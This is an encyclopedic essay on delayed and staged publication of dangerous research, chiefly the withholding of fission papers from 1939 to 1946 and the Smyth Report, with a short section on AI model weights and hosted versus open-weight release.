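# Delayed Publication of Dangerous Research and Staged Disclosure of Technical Details

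## What is held back, from whom, and until when

Delayed publication of dangerous research means withholding some or all of a finished piece of work from the public for a time because its spread could do harm. Scientists, governments and companies have done this with nuclear physics, ciphers, influenza viruses, software flaws and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The simplest form is an embargo, a period during which the holder does not publish a finished result. In staged disclosure, the holder releases the information in steps, each reaching more people or giving more detail than the last, and waits between steps for time to pass or conditions to be met.

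On 6 August 1945, President Harry Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima in the White House's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb* (1945). He said that neither American scientists nor their government made a habit of withholding scientific knowledge, and that normally "everything about the work with atomic energy would be made public". For now, though, the government would withhold the "technical processes" by which it made the bombs, along with some of the bombs' military uses, "pending further examination" of ways to protect the United States and other countries from sudden destruction.

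### The five parts of a delay

Truman's passage raises the questions that apply to any delay: which details the holder withholds and from whom, who decides, what condition ends the delay, and what evidence outsiders get in the meantime.

The 1945 official statements on the atomic bomb withheld a narrow set of technical details. Secretary of War Henry Stimson (1945), in *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson*, refused to describe the exact production methods or how the bombs work. But he and President Truman together disclosed the yield (more than 20,000 tons of TNT), the cost (about two billion dollars), the peak construction workforce (125,000), the plant sites, the main contractors and the essential ore, uranium. They also gave details that a physicist could use: Truman said that the explosive charge was "exceedingly small", and Stimson said that producing "one of the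 elements" gave off a great deal of heat.

Information about the project was withheld from many people besides the enemy. Few of the project's workers knew what they were making because, as Stimson explained, each learned only what the job required. Congress voted the money on the assurance of the Secretary of War and the Chief of Staff, and the press kept quiet at the request of the Office of Censorship. In a radio address of 9 August, reprinted by the history site Bunk, Truman named Great Britain, Canada and the United States as the three governments that had the secret. Scientists from these countries who worked in the same section of the field exchanged everything, but the governments could share information on the design and running of large plants only if it would speed up weapons for the war then in progress.

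Truman had the final say over the text, and many others, all of them insiders, contributed to it. According to Prologue Magazine's *Release When Ready* (2005), officials worked on it for weeks, and on 30 July Stimson asked Truman to approve a revised draft. Truman replied that they could release it when ready "but not sooner than August 2". Stimson's telegram in *Department of the Army Files* lists minor British suggestions among the reasons for the revision. A draft reproduced by Nebraska Studies leaves the target city blank but already contains the passage on withholding technical processes. For the longer run, Truman wanted Congress to consider a commission, while Stimson chaired an interim committee of eight, with four project physicists as scientific advisers.

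Truman's condition for release is the weakest part of the arrangement because he set no date or test of success and named nobody to certify the result. Three days later he said the three governments would keep the secret "until means have been found to control the bomb". That wording could justify withholding it forever, because means of control may never be found, whereas an examination can be finished. For outsiders to be able to enforce a promise of release, the holder has to tie it to something they can observe, such as a calendar date or the arrival of a software fix.

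After Hiroshima, the public knew that the bomb worked but had only the government's word that the technical processes had to stay secret. Stimson said that during the war, because Congress could not keep a close check on the spending, "eminently qualified scientists and industrial leaders" periodically reviewed key scientific phases of the project and judged whether its potential warranted the cost. Holders of secrets still ask a trusted reader to inspect what others cannot and vouch for it. Much depends on that reader's independence, and Stimson did not say who had picked the reviewers.

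### A ladder of detail

"Technical processes" is a broad term. Knowledge about fission falls roughly into five levels, and an imitator who obtains one level still has to do the work of the levels below it in the table.

| Rung | In the case of fission | What it spares an imitator |
|---|---|---|
| That the thing is possible | A bomb has exploded | The fear of spending a fortune on a dead end |
| The principle | A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which throws out more neutrons that split further nuclei | The search for a mechanism |
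| The key measurements | How many neutrons each fission yields, and how much material a chain reaction needs | Long instrument work, and approaches that the numbers rule out |
| The working procedure | How to produce the material, shape it and set it off | Much of the trial and error |
| The finished object | The bomb | Everything |

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), supplied the vocabulary that people now use for such risks. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may do harm or enable someone to do it. The definition excludes falsehoods, though they can also hurt people. A data hazard comes from specifics such as measurements and procedures, and his examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from knowing that something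 is possible or understanding its general principle, even without the details. For example, the bare idea of a fission bomb may be enough to guide a capable developer, who can work out the rest.

Some levels of disclosure save other researchers more work than others, and knowing that a thing is possible may save the most. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared science to codebreaking, where the most useful thing to know is that the message is not gibberish. He reasoned that the largest single disclosure about atomic explosives was that they exist, and that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is "already some fifty per cent of his way" towards it. The fifty per cent is a figure of speech, but the reasoning is sound, and the bomb's budget illustrates it. Truman called the project the "greatest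 scientific gamble in history". A government that gave a bomb one chance in ten of working would have had to value it at more than twenty billion dollars to justify spending two billion. After Hiroshima, a country with enough scientists and industry could spend the same two billion with far better odds. The White House could not have used the bomb without revealing that one could be built.

The principle of fission was already public, so only measurements and procedures could still be protected. Physicists had published openly on fission in 1939, and Stimson conceded that before the war the fundamental knowledge was "widely known in many countries, both Allied and Axis".

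An American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, later tested how much protection the secrecy of procedures gave. In the spring of 1964 it set a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified literature alone, in the Nth Country Experiment. According to records published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, the organisers isolated the designers from the rest of the laboratory because a colleague's "raised eyebrows" might tell them that they were on the right track. Any group that ran experiments for them could use only techniques from the open literature. Within three years they had a design for a "credible" weapon, according to the Archive. Its *1960s "Nth Country Experiment"* (2003) reports, from press interviews with the designers, that they eventually learned their device would have matched the Hiroshima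 bomb if built. They had also started with Wiener's half of the answer, because everyone in 1964 knew that such bombs worked.

Building a nuclear bomb takes much more than a design. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Weekly Document 8* (2012) that somebody must also produce the fissile material, cast the explosives, make the parts and assemble the device without being killed. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Michael Aaron Dennis lists processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money and a test site as requirements in addition to the will and the physicists, and he calls his list incomplete.

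Published papers leave out some of the skill needed to repeat the work. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that weapons design relies on tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words, equations or diagrams. They argue that if the designers died out without successors, anyone who later returned to the work would partly be reinventing the bomb. In The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a published procedure saves an imitator less work than its completeness suggests, and keeping the text secret matters less where the work depends on practised skill than where a machine can carry it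 out from a file.

### Why a holder can wait but cannot recall

Publishing a result is irreversible because readers copy it and remember it, while a result kept secret can still be published later. This favours waiting when nobody yet knows how dangerous the result is.

The case for waiting is limited, because withholding a result keeps the choice open only until someone else finds or steals it. Wiener thought that any scientific secret would spread eventually, and that a decade was a long time to keep one. Work lost during the wait also cannot be recovered. During the Second World War, an integral equation that Wiener had helped to solve turned up in three military projects with different levels of secrecy. None could learn from the others, so it took the equivalent of three independent discoveries to bring the solution to all of them. Wiener, who intensely disliked military secrecy, estimated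 that this wasted six months to a year, and probably more. He thought an enemy would have had to make considerable use of the work to do as much damage.

Secrecy can also give information away. Bostrom uses the term attention hazard for the risk of drawing attention to potent ideas or data, including ones already in print, and he warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea may conclude that it is valuable. The Energy Department faced this problem in 1995, when it partly declassified the summary report of the Nth Country Experiment. Its heavy cuts extended to the bibliography of unclassified publications that the designers had read. Anyone could have found those works in a library, but the list would have saved readers from having to search for the useful ones.

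### Safety, priority, profit and military advantage

Danger is only one reason to hold a result back. A scientist may want to finish the follow-up experiments before a rival can begin them, a company may want its patent or product first, and an army may want a weapon that its opponents lack. Bostrom's typology helps to separate these motives. An enemy hazard is the risk that information will strengthen somebody who threatens us. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that it will strengthen a rival, who may mean no harm. A development hazard is the risk that progress in a field will create capabilities that could cause severe accidents or that many different people could abuse, whether or not a rivalry already exists. Delay for safety, in the strict sense, responds to a development hazard, while secrecy against an enemy protects one side and may do nothing for anyone else.

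Outsiders cannot tell from silence alone why information is being withheld. According to Stimson's statement, everyone who worked on the bomb in the United States, Britain and Canada had to assign any inventions in the field to their government. Stimson presented this as a way to keep the weapon out of the wrong hands. He also described atomic energy as the threshold of a new industrial art, and said that the governments would settle the exchangeable patent rights among themselves later. A reader in Paris or Moscow could not have told whether the requirement was a safeguard or a claim on a future industry, and it may well have been both.

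Checking is also hard because a person usually has to read a detail to judge whether it is dangerous, and the people who have read it tend to work for the holder. Bostrom observes that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that access to classified information was the chief source of power for many insiders. Such people may be sincere when they call publication a threat to the nation, because their own interests give them a motive to believe it.

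The condition for release is outsiders' best clue to why information is being withheld. A delay for priority should end once the paper is published, and a delay for profit once the patent or the head start is secure. Military secrecy has no reason to end while the advantage lasts. Someone who withholds information for safety should be ready to publish when a defence exists or the information is available elsewhere, and should meanwhile share it with people who could build the defence. By that standard, it is hard to tell what motivated the policy of August 1945. Truman made protection the condition for release, yet Stimson wrote on the same day that "any long-term policy of secrecy" could not avoid the risks, because the knowledge was already too widespread. On that view, secrecy could delay the risks, but neither man said for how long.

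### When the finished object is a file

Even with a perfect manual, building an atomic bomb requires uranium and a factory. In biology, published information brings a reader closer to a weapon, since the genomes of several lethal viruses are public and, as Bostrom notes, machines that synthesise DNA keep getting better and easier to obtain. An AI model is itself information, so the finished product can be published.

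A model such as the one behind a chatbot computes its answers using a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer typically starts with random weights, runs the model on enormous quantities of text or other data, and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce the model's errors. This training takes a great deal of computing power and produces a file containing the final weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and hardware big enough to run the model can use it without repeating the training. They can also alter it, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

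An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer may still keep the training data and methods secret. In that case, outsiders can use and modify the model but would struggle to build its successor from scratch.

Under hosted access, the developer keeps the model's weights on its own servers, and users send in requests and receive only the answers. The developer can monitor this traffic, block some requests, restrict who may use the service, or shut it down. If the developer discovers a danger after release, it can withdraw the model, although it cannot take back what users have already learned from the answers. If the weights were open, copies that people had already downloaded would keep working.

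## How physicists agreed to withhold fission papers, 1939 to 1940

Physicists began to withhold fission research years before the United States had an atomic bomb. In the spring of 1939, a few refugee physicists in the United States asked colleagues in America, Britain, France and Denmark to stop publishing results on uranium, but the attempt failed within weeks. In 1940, an American committee of scientists set up a similar scheme, which lasted, at least in name, until the last months of the war.

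### Szilard's closed circle

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution for England, had worried about the problem since 1933, more than five years before anyone discovered fission. He had thought of a chain reaction, in which neutrons, uncharged particles from the atomic nucleus, knock more neutrons out of each nucleus they strike. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did next. He patented the idea, which was then the only way a scientist could restrict the use of his work, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries agree to share results from the dangerous area only among themselves.

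Leading physicists in Britain thought that Szilard's chain reaction could not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money, and they regarded secrecy as foreign to science. Szilard had foreseen that many people would find any action premature "until it will be too late to take any action". On 21 December 1938, according to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. Within weeks he learned that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany had split uranium with neutrons, and he cabled to have the patent reinstated.

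Fission could sustain a chain reaction only if the neutrons from each split nucleus split at least one more nucleus on average. Some neutrons escape and other atoms absorb some, so each fission had to release well over one neutron. In January 1939, nobody had measured how many neutrons a fission released.

Szilard, now in New York, did not want to wait for the measurement. He sent word of his worry to Enrico Fermi, who had just left Fascist Italy for Columbia University, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that they might die of it. Szilard remembered that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing the possibility down and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

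On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group most likely to try the same experiment. He explained that uranium might release enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and that this might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. He added that physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep such results out of the journals, and that he would cable if they reached a decision. He did not ask Joliot to hold anything back. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and did not mention secrecy. Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski therefore knew that they had a competitor and had no reason to think he would wait. No cable came, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

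By then two teams at Columbia had found the same thing. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium for a neutron source, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons. Fermi's team borrowed the source and confirmed the result with a different experiment. They estimated about two neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Both teams sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, on 16 March, a day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go with the majority and arranged for the journal to delay printing.

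Then they heard about the French note, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris with terms that he and Szilard had drafted. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, the authors would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

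Ordinary publication establishes who found a result first and makes the result available to everyone. Under Szilard and Weisskopf's proposal, the journal's date of receipt would protect priority, much as a sealed deposit with an academy had done for earlier scientists, and only trusted laboratories would learn the content. Like Truman in 1945, they set no date for release and named nobody to judge when the danger had passed.

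Support came quickly. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft backed the plan, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist visiting the United States, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could hide important results from military experts. He cooperated anyway and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to consult him before publishing anything. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through his office, so he could put newcomers in touch with the organisers.

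### Why Joliot published

Around 5 April Joliot, Halban and Kowarski cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had received Szilard's letter but never the cable he had mentioned, and they had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about work by Richard Roberts at the Carnegie Institution. Roberts had seen the few neutrons that radioactivity releases seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction. But on 16 March Science Service wrongly presented the French result as a confirmation of his, so it looked to the French group as though the main facts were already public and others had received the credit. Szilard cabled back that Roberts's paper was harmless and that Roberts's group had promised to cooperate. Joliot replied that he had studied the question and favored publishing now.

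Weart adds reasons that the French recalled later. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two Central European refugees were promoting. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight. They also thought that manuscripts passing among laboratories in four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. They expected industrial nuclear power long before any bomb, and feared they would struggle to fund it if others published first.

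Joliot gave Szilard a narrower explanation in a letter of 19 April 1939. He wrote that his only reasons were that other laboratories were working on the question and that journals and newspapers had already explained the energy involved. He agreed with a pact in principle, provided it covered every laboratory able to do the work. He was unlikely to tell a rival that he was worried about money and priority, so the later recollections may well be more complete, though Kowarski gave some of his 28 years afterwards. Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the American government's official history of the bomb project, attributed the refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*, sent in before all the Americans had joined.

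At Columbia, Fermi and Szilard had left the decision on whether to publish to George Pegram, the head of physics. *Leo Szilard*, a history page from the US Department of Energy's OSTI, attributes the collapse of the scheme largely to Joliot. Szilard's account in *The Intellectual Migration* adds that Rabi had visited Urbana, Illinois, and found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber already knew the Columbia results. Rabi concluded that the secret was out, so Pegram decided to publish. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, who had promised to keep quiet. People who agree to keep results secret need to know who else is in the group, or they will mistake authorised sharing for a leak.

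The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April, and a week later *Nature* printed the French group's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The estimate was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and begin experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, independently of him, wrote to the War Office. Official research followed in both countries, and Weart thinks that the French paper may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union.

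It is less clear how much of this a pact would have prevented. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, a study of reactions to the discovery in 1939, write that it was common knowledge that year that an immensely destructive bomb had come closer. Science Service had put an explosive chain reaction in a headline in February. The idea of a bomb was therefore already public, and the French physicists gave specialists a number they could use to persuade officials to fund it. A pact might have delayed that for some months, until a laboratory outside it made the same measurement.

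### The trouble with a voluntary pact

The plan failed even though the French were as alarmed by Hitler as Weisskopf was. Several groups would have waited if all the others had. But once one group published, it took the credit, and the others would have been giving up their own priority to protect something already in print. Eugene Wigner, another of the Hungarian refugees, told the British physicist Paul Dirac at the time that the Americans were willing to cooperate, but that their interests might suffer if scientists in other countries published and they did not.

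An agreement to withhold papers can fail just because the laboratories doubt one another, since a laboratory that expects the others to publish has a reason to publish first. It is also less likely to hold when more laboratories are involved. If ten laboratories each had a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet, independently of one another, the chance that all ten would do so would be only about 35 per cent.

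Szilard argued that if the Americans kept withholding their papers, Joliot would have to stop publishing too, because they could read his results and he could not read theirs. Withholding would indeed have given the Americans an advantage in information, and a government racing for a weapon might care about little else. But academic physicists depended on recognition, and if Columbia had held out, Joliot would have received credit for the discovery even though Columbia's physicists knew more.

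Delaying publication does the most harm early in a scientist's career. Fermi already had a Nobel Prize and could miss a paper without much harm, while a student might have nothing else to show. In late April 1940 Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis on neutron absorption in uranium, which was already in proof. Szilard told Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's new uranium committee, that nobody should ask physicists without established reputations to make this sacrifice and offer nothing in return, and he suggested a special fund to supplement their salaries. The committee was almost inactive. At its meeting on 27 April 1940 Admiral Harold Bowen, an observer from the Navy, suggested that the uranium scientists might impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary.

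### Breit's committee

Szilard had not given up on secrecy. In July 1939 he wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still form "a sort of second line of defense" by withholding certain kinds of paper later. After war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, so an American who kept quiet no longer risked losing credit for a discovery to a paper from Paris.

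American journals kept printing almost everything. Szilard did hold back his own calculations for a reactor of uranium and graphite, a form of carbon, but he also used them to press the government for action on uranium. He sent the paper to the *Physical Review* in February 1940 and asked the editors not to print it yet. With Albert Einstein's help, he then told the government that the paper would appear unless officials asked him to withhold it and took some action. Briggs asked him to delay publication.

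Other authors had no such arrangement. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made a new element, neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. They had not seen how this related to fission. Physicists who had, including some in Britain, protested.

Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and sat in a division of its National Research Council, where he proposed a committee to control publication in American journals. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940 and Weart to about the beginning of June. The council set up a Reference Committee of nine under L. P. Eisenhart to cover every field of possible military interest, and Breit led its six-member subcommittee on uranium fission. He wrote to the journal editors without waiting for instructions.

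When an editor doubted whether a fission paper should appear, he sent a copy to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually circulated it by post to the whole subcommittee, which included Wigner, Pegram and the chemist Harold Urey, and then told the editor its decision. The subcommittee let harmless papers through and withheld others, which only a limited number of researchers would see. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, as a book or in some other form. Each would carry its original date, and its authors would receive an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

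Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure, but now "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Smyth described the arrangement as purely voluntary and very successful. Weart writes that physicists ran it with no government participation, which slightly overstates their independence because Briggs, who directed the National Bureau of Standards and chaired the official uranium committee, sat on Breit's subcommittee.

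Breit succeeded partly because he needed only the cooperation of American journal editors, who could keep a paper out of print even if its author objected. Szilard had needed the consent of every laboratory in four countries. Breit also wrote on behalf of a national body, while German troops were pursuing the remains of the French army. These conditions explain much of his success, which is therefore a poor guide to what scientists would accept in peacetime or while rivals abroad are still publishing.

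### The papers of 1946

Authors who withheld their papers were relying on Breit's promise. In January 1941 Glenn Seaborg, McMillan, Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl sent the *Physical Review* a letter about bombarding uranium with deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen. This produced neptunium, some of which decayed into what they suspected was a new element, number 94. Seaborg, Wahl and Kennedy confirmed the new element, plutonium, in a second letter in March. Both letters appeared in April 1946, about five years after the journal received them.

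APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes the release using letters from the archives of the American Physical Society. On 5 March 1946 Tate sent the society's president, Edward Condon, a list of 18 withheld letters and articles and gave him the chance to stop their publication. Condon took three weeks to answer. He wrote that more delay would do harm by interfering with research, but that with a spy scare going on he wanted to have "checked every possible way". He referred Tate to Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as chairman of the Manhattan Project's declassification committee.

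Tolman replied on 4 April that the work belonged to its authors and that no law obliged them or the editor to consult anybody. He still thought it prudent to take advice, because something in the papers might violate the Espionage Act, and he suggested asking John Ruhoff, who was leading the declassification work. Tate had already warned Tolman that it was probably too late to stop the letters. He had judged the matter for himself, on the grounds that the authors were in favour and that he saw nothing in the letters that the Smyth report had not already indicated. No surviving letter shows whether Tate ever asked Ruhoff.

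Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, so they did not lose credit by waiting. But nobody was obliged to keep the promise. The authors depended on an editor who had kept their manuscripts and would accept some personal risk to print them.

Szilard's reactor paper fared worse. In April 1946 he told Tate that he was sure it contained nothing secret but did not think an author should make that decision. He read the army's secret declassification guide, decided that the paper passed, and sent in a shortened version with new notes. In July the editors refused it and offered to print only the text he had originally submitted. They had some reason to refuse, since a paper published six years late to establish priority loses its value as a record if the author can revise it. But readers in 1946 would have learned more from the revision.

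Szilard accepted the original text, but by August the army had asked him not to publish for the time being. It had also mentioned Patent Office objections that he did not understand. The government had filed a patent application in his name. According to a note in *The Intellectual Migration*, the journal's delay became indefinite, and the paper came out after the war only as a numbered declassified report.

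### Did the secrecy hold Germany back?

The best-known argument that withholding papers made a difference rests on a single measurement. Neutrons leave a split nucleus too fast to cause many further fissions in natural uranium, so a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Carbon looked like the only practical choice, but nobody knew whether it absorbed too many neutrons. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Anderson measured the absorption in graphite bought with the first government money and found it extremely small. Szilard suggested keeping the value secret. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram, who had decided in favor of publishing a year earlier, now asked Fermi to withhold the value.

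Later in 1940 German scientists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed a substantial share of the neutrons. From then on they relied on heavy water, which contains deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but they never obtained enough. Weart claims only that publishing the American value "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

Historians of the German project object that Germany did not reject graphite simply because of one faulty measurement. Mark Walker, for example, notes that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the poor result to impurities in the graphite. On this account, army officials knew that pure enough graphite would work but judged it too expensive compared with heavy water. If so, publishing the Columbia value would mostly have confirmed what some Germans already knew, though it could have strengthened the case for paying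 for purer graphite. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have been a long way from a bomb.

Withholding the carbon value also kept it from French and British physicists, who were never the intended targets. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were committed to deuterium, and the British followed them and considered carbon an unlikely choice. Under the terms Szilard and Weisskopf had proposed in 1939, cooperating laboratories in both countries would have received the value in manuscript.

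A better case for secrecy is a paper that Louis Turner of Princeton sent to Szilard in late May 1940. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, which slow neutrons do not split. Turner pointed out that uranium-238 in a reactor would absorb neutrons and change by steps into a new element, which he predicted would also undergo fission. This was plutonium, and Weart describes the paper as a prescription for the easiest route to a bomb. Turner thought his speculation too wild to do any harm, and neither Fermi nor Szilard had thought of the possibility before reading it. An author can easily fail to see that a result is dangerous, and Turner's paper stayed out of print only because he asked Szilard, who persuaded him to delay it, partly by implying that an official move to withhold papers was already under way.

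Three weeks later, McMillan and Abelson published a letter on neptunium that revealed the first step of Turner's process. According to Smyth, Cockcroft suggested investigating plutonium in a letter of December 1940. German physicists could have followed the same reasoning from the neptunium letter, so withholding Turner's paper probably gained some time but could not have kept the idea secret permanently.

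### Silence as a clue

Physicists could also learn from what their colleagues did not print. In January 1939, a secretary at Columbia opened a telegram by mistake. Szilard learned that it described Joliot's experiments as secret, and he guessed that they concerned fission. Joliot had probably not started any fission experiments yet, but he soon did, and the guess helped prompt Szilard's letter of 2 February.

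Breit's censorship was easier to notice. TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was free of secrecy.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals. He had a personal reason to look, because he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported two years earlier that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. A bookseller's history blog, JF Ptak Science Books, repeats the claim that the Americans' failure to respond to a Soviet discovery helped convince the Soviets of this. It adds that the Americans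 had another motive for not replying, since Stalin had signed a pact with Hitler in 1939. Moscow also had warnings besides Flerov's letter, because Soviet spies had obtained British documents on the bomb by 1942.

Smyth records that editors were soon sending Breit's subcommittee almost no manuscripts, because most American physicists had gone into war work. The subcommittee therefore could not have hidden the gap simply by approving more papers.

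## What the United States published after 1945 and what it promised

The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the army's programme to build the atomic bomb, began planning in early 1944 what to publish after they had used it. American journals were still withholding papers on fission at the time. Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the project's leaders released Henry Smyth's official history, usually called the Smyth Report. Over the following year, the American government adopted a scheme for declassifying the project's papers and offered to share the rest of its knowledge with other countries in stages if they accepted international control of atomic energy.

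### The Smyth Report

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, knew that the first bomb would prompt questions from reporters and physicists. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, officials thought that releasing selected information would make it easier to keep the most sensitive parts secret. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the government's senior science administrators, also wanted to publish the essential scientific facts and credit individual scientists. They asked for a rather detailed history that would do both in a September 1944 letter, quoted in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*. Groves expected the credit to help security too, because people who had received recognition would have less reason to talk.

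Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project, agreed on written rules for the contents with Richard Tolman, one of Groves's scientific advisers. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, reprints them. They come down to three tests:

- The information was important to a reasonable understanding of the project, or it was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
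- Competent scientists generally knew it already, or could deduce or guess it from what they knew and from the fact that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a small group could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. A small group meant 15 people, of whom no more than five were senior.

Quist takes the rules to mean that an item had to pass all three tests. The original wording joins the last two with "or", which would allow dangerous information as long as competent scientists could guess it. The finished book seems to fit this looser reading better. For example, Smyth wrote that large reactors at Hanford, Washington, had made plutonium for the project. That fact was directly relevant to bombs, and no college laboratory could have established it in a year.

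The college-laboratory test judges a secret by how much work someone else would need to rediscover it. Its weakness is that it assesses each secret separately. A government with 1,000 scientists could put 66 groups of 15 to work at once, but each item would still take one group a year, and Smyth's book saved the government that work on every item it included.

Groves excluded everything about the construction of a bomb. In April 1945 Smyth wrote to Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, that the nuclear physics could stay but the solutions to the ordnance problems had to be removed. The metallurgy and much of the chemistry also had to be removed, because the average scientist could not get the materials for such work. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz argues that these cuts left the public with the false impression that physicists had made the bomb almost by themselves.

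Groves was less worried about the broad picture, such as which methods of producing bomb material had worked, because he thought anyone could piece it together from newspapers. Some people objected even then that the broad picture would help a newcomer more than the details would. A newcomer who knows which methods work can solve the detailed problems as they arise, but with only the details may spend years on a method that fails.

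The book also set limits on what project members could say. They could repeat anything in it, but Groves warned in his foreword that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without authorisation faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. In *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, the physicist Frank von Hippel says the report's purpose was to show project veterans and journalists where the limits lay. The limits applied to Smyth as well. When the publisher McGraw-Hill found his text dull and suggested a rewrite, he refused because he would have had to take the new version through the censors again. Princeton University Press published the book as it stood and sold almost 127,000 copies.

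### What the Soviet programme got from it

James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, could not see why the Americans wanted to publish such a document, and he became alarmed when he read it. Groves and Conant persuaded him that the report might be needed to protect the essential facts. Truman approved the release on 9 August 1945, and the War Department gave copies to the press two days later.

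Soviet printers had typeset a Russian translation of the Smyth Report by the middle of November. A state publishing house issued about 30,000 copies at the end of January 1946, and many went to scientists and engineers on the Soviet bomb project. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled in *The Gulag Archipelago* that he had the book for two nights in a labour camp and later gave a talk on it from memory to a scientific society that prisoners had formed in a Moscow cell.

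One sentence provides the best evidence of how closely Soviet specialists read Smyth's book. In the army's first printing, Smyth mentioned that some fission products had very nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working, an effect physicists call poisoning because the products absorb neutrons that the chain reaction needs. The Princeton edition of September 1945 omitted the sentence. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the Russian translation with both editions and found that it included the sentence word for word, although the translators had worked mainly from the Princeton edition. They had evidently compared the two editions, and the deletion showed them which sentence the Americans regretted publishing.

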